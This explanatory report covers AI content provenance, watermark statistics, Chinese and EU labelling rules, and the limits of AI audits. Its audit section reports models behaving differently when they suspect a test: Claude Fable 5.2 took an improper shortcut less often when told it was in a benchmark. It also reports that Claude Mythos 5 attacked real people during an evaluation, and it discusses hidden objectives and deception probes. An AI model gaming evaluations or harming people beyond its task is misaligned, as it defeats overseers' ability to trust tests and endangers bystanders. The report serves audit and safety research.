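Images and text are usually shared without records of the system that made them. Suppose a loan applicant sends a bank a picture of a payslip. The bank would like to know whether it came from a camera or an AI system, and whether anyone has edited it since. It would also like to know the origins of its supplier's scoring model, which may combine another company's base model with data from several sources. Signed records can provide much of this information, but only if everyone who handles the file keeps them.

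### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has the most developed format for media. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that a camera or program first writes assertions, which are statements such as "an AI system generated this image" or "someone cropped it". One assertion normally contains a hash of the content, called a hard binding. A claim lists the assertions and their hashes, and whoever vouches for them signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which is usually embedded in the file.

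Signing takes time and sometimes requires an online service, so C2PA recommends making a manifest only at significant moments, such as when someone creates an image or exports it from an editing program. To check the payslip, the bank's software would go through these steps:

1. It finds the most recent manifest and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the signature on the claim and whether it trusts the signer.
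3. It checks the timestamp and whether anyone had revoked the signer's certificate.
4. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
5. It repeats the process for any earlier images that went into this one, which have their own manifests.
6. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.

If every step succeeds, the bank knows that this signer made these statements about this exact picture, but whether they are true depends on the signer. A camera could validly sign a photograph of a fake scene displayed on a monitor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this with a depth check that distinguishes a real three-dimensional subject from a flat screen. The check should help news photographers more than the bank, since a genuine payslip is also flat. The service covered only still images as of December 2026.

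The format is also becoming an international standard. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* describes a draft ISO version on a fast track, so a positive vote leads straight to publication. The draft was out for comment among ISO's members in January 2025. C2PA has since released version 2.3, which it says adds live video and plain text documents, so a buyer should specify which version it wants. A related ISO standard, JPEG Trust, came out in January 2025 and is already due for revision.

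### When the metadata disappears

A manifest is metadata, so it is easily lost. Social media platforms often remove metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*), and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Without the manifest, the bank loses the signer's identity, the editing history and the means to detect later changes. The software then can't distinguish a stripped AI image from an ordinary unsigned photograph.

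Even if a platform keeps the manifest, shrinking the image changes its hash, so the check fails although nobody acted dishonestly. To avoid this, the platform would have to sign a new manifest that records the resizing and refers to the original.

Simpler metadata has the same weakness and is also unsigned. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Meta read caption and source fields to label AI images. This works well when people cooperate, but a forger can delete the fields or add them to a real photograph.

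One remedy is a soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that survives moderate changes to the image. The software uses it to look up a copy of the manifest in a database. Rijsbosch and colleagues consider this combination more robust than metadata alone, although it requires someone to run the database.

### Watermarks in text

Text copied from a chatbot into an email normally carries no metadata, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. In one well-known method, before writing each token, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the model's vocabulary into a marked set and an unmarked set, then makes the marked tokens slightly more likely. A reader sees ordinary prose, but a detector with the key can reconstruct the sets and count the marked tokens.

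Let T be the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary in the marked set, and g the number of marked tokens in the text. Someone who knows nothing of the key should produce about γT marked tokens by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For 200 tokens with half the vocabulary marked, chance would give about 100 marked tokens. If the detector counts 130, then

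z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. That figure is not the probability that this particular text is unmarked. A detector that checked a million human-written letters at this threshold would flag about 11 of them.

The signal weakens quickly as texts get shorter. With 40 tokens and the same 65% share of marked tokens, the count is 26 and z is only about 1.90. About one in 35 unmarked texts would score this high.

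Editing weakens it too. Suppose someone replaces 80 of the original 200 tokens with their own words. The other 120 still contain about 78 marked tokens, and the new ones contain about 40 by chance. The total of 118 gives a z of about 2.55, or odds of roughly 1 in 180. The real drop is probably larger, because each replaced word also changes the marked set for the words that follow. Translation replaces nearly every token, so the count falls towards 100 and z towards zero.

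Predictable text is also hard to mark, because a model that has to quote a law or copy an account number has little choice of words. Repetition can produce a false alarm, because the formula treats every token as an independent draw. A form letter that repeats a phrase ten times may count the same chance match ten times, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence once.

Providers now watermark text on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 watermark their text wherever Anthropic offers them, and add signed metadata to generated files where possible. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the watermark adds no hidden characters and cannot identify a person, organisation or chat. It can therefore suggest that Claude helped write a letter, but it cannot show who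 asked for it. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, adds that the watermark can survive some editing.

### Fingerprints and visible labels

Image watermarks work on a similar principle, but they alter pixels, the frequencies used in compression, or the random noise from which an image generator starts. With fingerprinting, the provider computes and stores a short description of each image without changing the image itself. One simple method shrinks the image to 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Compressing the image may change only a few of the 64 values, whereas two unrelated images differ in about half.

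A fingerprint still works after someone removes all the metadata, but only for images in the database. The database also becomes a record of what people made. Visible labels don't create this privacy problem and can be read without software, but anyone can crop them out.

| Method | Where the evidence is | What commonly destroys it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file | Screenshots and platforms that remove metadata | Public software and a list of trusted signers |
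| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or words | Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation | The provider's detector or key |
| Fingerprint | In a database | Large changes, or deletion of the stored entry | Access to the database |
| Visible label | On the content | Cropping or painting over it | Nothing |

None of these methods can show that a payslip is false. A photograph that an honest applicant straightened with an AI tool might carry an AI mark, and a forger could avoid the mark by using an openly released model with its watermark switched off.

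### Tracing the parts of a model

The same techniques apply to the files that make up an AI system. A publisher signs a model by signing a list of its files' hashes. A bank that downloads the model can then confirm that nobody has replaced or damaged the files since they were signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in 2025. As with other signed records, a valid signature does not show that the model is accurate or safe.

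A dataset record describes the training data's source, collection date, licence and cleaning process. It should also include a hash of the exact version. This is harder for web data because some datasets are only lists of addresses, and a hash of the list does not show what the pages contained on the day of training.

An AI bill of materials combines these records in one machine-readable inventory. For the loan model, it could list the base model, the datasets used to adapt it, the software libraries, and the hash and supplier of each. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as inventories of ordinary software. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has had dedicated fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. The ISO/IEC standard published for SPDX in 2021 is based on an older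 version without the AI fields, so a contract that cites only that standard would miss most of the information needed to trace an AI model.

The inventory is most useful when a problem arises earlier in the supply chain. If researchers discover that attackers poisoned a popular dataset, a bank with good inventories can search them for the dataset's hash and find the affected models within minutes. Without inventories, the bank has to write to every supplier and wait for replies.

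The supplier writes the inventory, and outsiders can check some entries more easily than others. Scanners can often recognise the libraries in a piece of software, but they can't reliably extract a list of training datasets from a model's weights. An omitted dataset could therefore go unnoticed unless the supplier also committed to its training records.

Adapting a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches, much as resizing an image invalidates its signature. The company that adapted the model has to sign the new version and name the old one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 15 of 30 image generators, taken from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, used other organisations' models under their own brand without disclosing which models they were.

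### How many image generators mark their output

Those 30 were part of a wider test of 50 popular image generators. The other 20 were ten tools that companies built on their own models and ten systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then examined the files, the documentation and any available code.

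| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model, disclosed | 15 | 6 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Another organisation's model, undisclosed | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Only five systems, a tenth of the sample, used C2PA, which signs its metadata. Four systems (8%) always added a visible label, and another five added one unless the user ticked a box or paid.

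Marks often disappeared when one company built on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs included an open-source watermark in some of their models, but the researchers could not find it in many of the systems that used those models. This is probably the most important result for regulators because a few developers supplied most of the models that the other companies disclosed.

The researchers may have missed some marks because they could test for only two kinds of invisible watermark and otherwise relied on providers' documentation. The results date from before the EU's marking duty applied. The test ended when the researchers saved each image, so it does not measure how many platforms would have kept or displayed the mark.

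Most later evidence of adoption is about who participates. C2PA said in February 2026 that over 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its format, and announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. This evidence suggests broad support, especially among large companies, but it doesn't show what share of their images members sign.

### China's labelling standard

China requires labels on AI-generated content to follow a fixed format. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the labeling duties, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Mandatory standards have almost the same authority as laws and regulations, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*,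 which translates the standard.

The standard sets specific requirements for visible and audible labels. Label text on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side is long, or 54 pixels for a 1,080 by 1,920 pixel image. A video label must appear in the opening frame and last at least two seconds. An audio label can be spoken or use the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

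The hidden label is a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC". It records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, and holds names and reference numbers for the company that generated it and the platform that distributed it. It also has two reserved fields, one of which the generating company can use to protect the label's integrity. The standard permits watermarks but does not require them. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that the standards body followed up with six guides on metadata for different media, metadata security and detection.

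A regulator can test compliance with such a format using a short program that reads the field and measures the text. However, a company can comply without signing the metadata, and a user can then remove or forge the label without special skill.

China compensates for this partly by giving duties to others in the chain. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that platforms must check for labels and add warnings, and that app stores must check whether apps comply. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025).

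### Article 50 and the EU's code

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format that makes them detectable. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

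The duties began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking rule. To make the four properties concrete, the Commission arranged for independent experts to draft a voluntary code, published in June 2026. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique currently has all four properties for most content. The code therefore normally requires two layers:

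- **Signed metadata.** The provider records that the content is AI-generated, then signs and timestamps the record. The code names no format, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that qualifies.
- **An invisible watermark.** This is a backup for when the metadata disappears. It is the only layer required for free-form text, and very short text is exempt.

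The threshold for text is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The statistics of detection are another reason to exempt texts below the threshold.

Few providers were ready to meet the code's standard in 2025. None of the 50 image generators in the Rijsbosch study had both C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark that the researchers could identify.

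Providers must also offer a detector, normally for free. For free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. This is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it would prevent ordinary applicants from checking a claim that AI wrote their letter.

The code sets no numerical pass mark. Providers measure their own error rates, using internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. They must also test against ordinary processing, which under the code includes paraphrasing and repeated translation. Since these can erase a watermark based on word choice, compliance depends largely on how an authority interprets "technically feasible".

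The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have found the code adequate. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough. This is similar to the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but weaker, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

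By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues tested image generators from ten companies that use their own models, but only two of those companies, Google and OpenAI, are on the list. The other eight may still mark their images, as Adobe did in the study, but authorities will have to assess their methods case by case.

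| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems |
| Metadata | Fixed fields, signature optional | Signed and timestamped under the code |
| Watermark | Encouraged | Required under the code, except for very short text |
| Visible label | Fixed wording, size and duration | Duty to disclose, with an optional EU icon |
| Platforms | Must check labels and add warnings | The code encourages them to keep metadata |

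### The other parties in the chain

C2PA has a detailed specification, working products and powerful supporters, but a credential can still fail to reach the person who needs it. The image generator has to add it, the editing program has to update it, the platform has to keep it, and the viewer's software has to display it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the credential reaches the viewer only 41% of the time, and better cryptography would not raise that figure.

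The companies involved in these steps also have different interests. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that providers often want to offer customers images without any sign of AI, while large developers have reasons to mark them, such as keeping AI-generated images out of their own training data. Platforms save bandwidth by deleting metadata. China's rules address this more directly because they bind platforms as well as generators. The EU's marking duty covers only providers of AI systems, and the code merely encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata.

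Detectors have a similar coordination problem. IPTC points out that if an image has lost its metadata, a fact-checker has to try each provider's detector in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this by adopting a common way to route queries, marking the content with a public signpost to the right detector, or building a shared detector. The signpost would probably take fact-checkers the least effort, but it helps only if it survives the editing that removed the metadata.

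Keeping every credential intact would create privacy risks. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software has C2PA built in and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. WITNESS (2026) asked for the code to let signatories remove personal information from provenance records when the person requests it or the record doesn't need it. The final code encourages providers to leave personal information out of the AI label and to store any necessary personal information separately.

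For the payslip, the bank would do better to look for proof that the document is genuine than for a mark showing that AI generated it, because such a mark would need the forger's cooperation. A payroll company could sign each payslip when it issues it, and the applicant could forward the original file. The payroll company, the applicant and the bank would all have to cooperate, and all three benefit if an honest application succeeds.

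## What can audits and tests establish, and what access do they need?

A bank needs audits and tests to find out whether a model works well, even if it has a complete log, proof of which model ran and an inventory of the model's parts. Tests of a model's outputs can show that it has a capability, or estimate how often it makes mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that it has no hidden tendency to behave badly in untested circumstances. Access to the model's internals could help, but the methods for using it are immature.

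### Levels of access

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe five levels of access, based on a taxonomy by Stephen Casper and colleagues. For the loan model, they would work roughly like this:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | How often the model errs on test cases, and whether changing one detail changes the score |
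| Outside-the-box | Documents such as test reports and summaries of the training data | Whether the supplier says it tested this version, and on which groups |
| Grey-box | Internal calculations, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure environment | Whether the model infers an applicant's ethnicity from other details |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process | Which stage of training introduced a bias |
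| State-embedded | Whatever a government's legal powers let its officials see | Depends on those powers |

The last level describes who does the audit, so it doesn't fit well on the same scale as the others.

Auditors don't always need access to a model's internals. They can test whether a lending model scores men and women differently by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. To find out whether it wrongly refuses one group more often, they need to know which applicants would have repaid, and they can't learn that from its weights. Internal access matters more when an auditor has reason to think the outputs are misleading.

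### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 test applications through the loan model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The auditor looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1%

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

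A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 failures a year at a bank that handles 200,000 applications a year. A regulator might want a bound of one in a million for a failure that could cause a catastrophe, and establishing that bound would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, the model might respond the same way to all 30 versions of a scenario. The 3,000 tests would then provide little more information than 100 tests, for which the bound is about 3%.

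The second assumption is that real use resembles the test. If only 30 of the 3,000 test applicants were self-employed, a test with no failures supports only an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate for self-employed people. A bank that later markets its loans to freelancers could not rely on the 0.1% figure for them.

The third is that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. A simple scoring formula cannot tell the two apart, but advanced language models often can.

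### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

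凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) says that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or acting differently, but a cautious auditor might decide to count only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion. At that rate, 3,000 tests would leave 120, and a clean record on those would bound the failure rate at only about 2.5%. Even this figure assumes that the model's reasoning mentions a test whenever the model notices one.

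It is more useful to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour than whether it has that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way regardless. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

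These percentages cannot show a trend across studies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for an earlier model, which is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The UK test used different scenarios, and the 43% figure counted only cases linked to a choice.

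A direct way to measure invariance is to run the same test with and without a clue that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, in which the task offered the model an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

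An auditor who had run only the version with the clue would have underestimated the rate almost fivefold. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one task with an unusually blatant clue. Such experiments are expensive, so peralice tried only one clue. But the method needs only ordinary access and would be a sensible addition to any audit that relies on a clean record.

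Failing a test is more informative than passing it, because a failure still counts against a model that suspected it was being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

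### The audit gap

Laws and guidelines increasingly refer to dangers that are hard to test for, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators are accepting behavioural tests as evidence for claims the tests cannot support. They call the result fragile assurance, meaning that an independent party cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not justify the conclusion, though the claim may still be true.

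Behavioural tests are often adequate for decomposable claims, which break down into measurable parts such as an error rate, a difference between groups or the presence of a capability. Absence claims are claims that a model has no hidden objective or no disposition to deceive. Behavioural tests may be unable to establish these, because a model that conceals a hidden objective throughout a test can leave exactly the same record as a model without one.

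Seth and Sankarapu then examined 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines and companies' own safety frameworks. For each one they compared two levels of access:

- A is the level that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes.
- V is the highest level that independent evaluators can routinely obtain.

The audit gap is how far V falls below A. An instrument is rated green if V is at least as high as A, amber if V is lower but controlled access to the model could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not yet have at scale. V is based on the voluntary agreements that four evaluators (UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) had with developers in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements.

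| Rating | Number | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | The EU AI Act's articles 14, 16 and 43, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed |
| Amber | 16 | Among others, the EU AI Act's Article 55, NIST's two AI frameworks and the Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| No rating | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

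Singapore did best because most of AI Verify's claims are about properties its tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs and bias on set metrics. Its rating is half amber because the toolkit does not cover hidden objectives or deception.

The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that V reflects a view about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain, and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. Re-rating the five most contestable amber rows would not change their conclusion that no instrument is green for all its claims. Their text also miscounts the red rows as four, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice, and includes a strategy that the United Arab Emirates published in 2017 among its 17 instruments from after 2019. Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, a company that might benefit if regulators demanded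 more technical audits.

A bigger problem is that the colours do not consistently follow the definition. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same entry for access, since both accept evidence from outputs and documents, yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Independent evaluators can already obtain outputs and many documents, so by the definition SB 53 should have little or no gap. Seth and Sankarapu rated it red because no amount of such evidence can show that catastrophic dangers are absent.

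Auditors face a gap in inference when nobody knows how to prove a claim about a model, even with access to it. A contract or a law can give an auditor access, but it can't supply a missing method of proof, so lawmakers have to ask for a narrower claim or wait for better science.

It is also debatable whether these laws require proof that dangers are absent. SB 53 requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report makes sense only if developers can rule out certain dangers. They concede that many regulators deliberately require a documented process because nobody can verify the outcome. If these laws do the same, the red rating is still useful as a warning against treating compliance as proof of safety.

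They also argue that the gap will persist because pressure to release products quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favour behavioural evidence. As signs of a retreat, they cite the UK institute's replacement of "Safety" with "Security" in its name and Google DeepMind's shift away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. They expect this retreat but have not measured a trend. Evaluators have since gained considerably more access to at least one developer, which counts against a general retreat.

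### Evidence from inside a model

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works towards an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the response if the total is high enough:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the probe's weights, w, and the constant, b, using examples that they have already labelled as honest or deceptive.

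Seth and Sankarapu cite a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which such probes achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic scenarios involving concealment. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

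The researchers had the model's weights and activations, and labelled examples set aside for testing. Independent auditors usually have none of these. The results are also weak evidence about kinds of deception that the examples left out.

As with tests of model identity, false alarms matter when the behaviour is rare. If 1,000 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would produce 950 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms. The flags could help an auditor decide which transcripts to read, but they would be poor grounds for a penalty.

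Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. A probe might reveal that the loan model infers ethnicity from an applicant's postcode, even when the inference does not affect the score. Activation patching tests for an effect by replacing some activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changes. A third method compares the model before and after safety training to see whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during training.

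Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that combines all three:

1. The developer makes a testable claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. It supplies a probe, a patching result and a before-and-after comparison, as well as ordinary refusal rates.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the patching effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rates. The comparison must show that the pattern grew stronger with safety training.
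4. The verifier repeats the work in a trusted execution environment, which keeps the weights secret.
5. Both sides fix the computing budget beforehand, at perhaps one day on a single advanced chip.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the results.

Publishing failures and setting minimums independently are good safeguards for any audit. Requiring three kinds of evidence also makes it harder for a developer to pass by training a model to satisfy only one of them.

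But the pilot would not cover the claims that motivated it. The first step requires a claim that a verifier can decide from test examples. A verifier can decide this way whether a model refuses to help with weapons, but not whether it has no hidden objectives, because nobody has a complete set of examples of hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. They think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights remains an aspiration. If the pilots fail, they want governments to ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

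There is some evidence that internal access helps to find hidden objectives, at least planted ones. In an exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams had to discover an objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did better than one that had no access to the training data. Because that team lacked the data, the exercise doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

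### Internal evidence in audit reports

Auditors also have to use internal evidence correctly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested a format for presenting it. A package contains short entries from interpretability tools that an auditor can cite to support a finding, and each entry includes its source and caveats.

The auditor in the experiment was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It wrote 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, using ten sets of evidence. The internal evidence showed how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed each passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. For misuse of evidence, a lower score is better.

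| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected extracts and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone cited more entries than those based on the extracts and notes (10.1 on average, compared with 3.9), but tied their claims less closely to the passage. Combining the two sources produced the most useful reports, although it gave the auditor much more material. The misuse scores exaggerate the contrast, because reviewers were looking for misuse of internal evidence, and the reports based on the extracts and notes had none to misuse.

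Yoo also gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong case without disclosing this. The auditor still cited 9.7 entries per report, nearly as many as before. Of these 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, so their conclusions were broadly correct even though they cited irrelevant evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

Internal evidence was unlikely to help much with this task, because how a small model processes a law reveals little about what the law means. It might be more useful in an audit of the model itself. Larger models or human experts might notice the mismatch. However, the wrong-case check is easy to repeat, and a regulator could use it to test whether an audit firm reads the evidence it cites.

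### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published three assessments of Anthropic's models within three weeks in 2026, with different access for each.

| Date | Subject | METR's evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Risk of harm from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it |
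| 5 November | Risk from AI that automates research | A private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information |
| 9 November | Research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Use of the model through an interface, and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit it |

The October review assessed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long written argument whose case on misalignment rests on eight claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

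In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight. When Anthropic reviewed the text, it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

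Reading documents was therefore enough to find serious weaknesses in the argument, but not to determine whether the models were misaligned. METR's stated reason for agreeing is also temporary. Behavioural tests can provide reasonable evidence that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, but each new model needs new evidence, and eventually one may fail the tests.

Given greater access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That conclusion would have been difficult to draw from outside. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material.

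The third assessment relied on weaker access. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. For a broader view of automated research at the company, METR referred readers to a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information.

Shortly before these assessments appeared, Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access. From 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same use of Anthropic's internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR did not use this access for its review of 20 October, which it based only on the risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February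 to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

All of this access is voluntary. A company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal duty to grant access could solve both problems, provided that the law specifies what auditors are entitled to see.

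### What auditors will test against

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois's new law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. Auditors will need criteria before then, because an audit compares what an organisation did with what it should have done.

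The obvious criterion for an audit is the developer's own safety policy. If the company promises in its policy to run a test before each release, an auditor can check whether it did. This requires documents, logs and interviews, and auditors in other industries already do similar work. But a company can make such an audit easy to pass by promising very little.

Legal texts often provide no better criterion. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu note that the article sets no threshold for accuracy and specifies no method of checking. One auditor could pass a bank because its loan officers had attended a training course, while another could fail the same bank because the officers misread a third of the scores.

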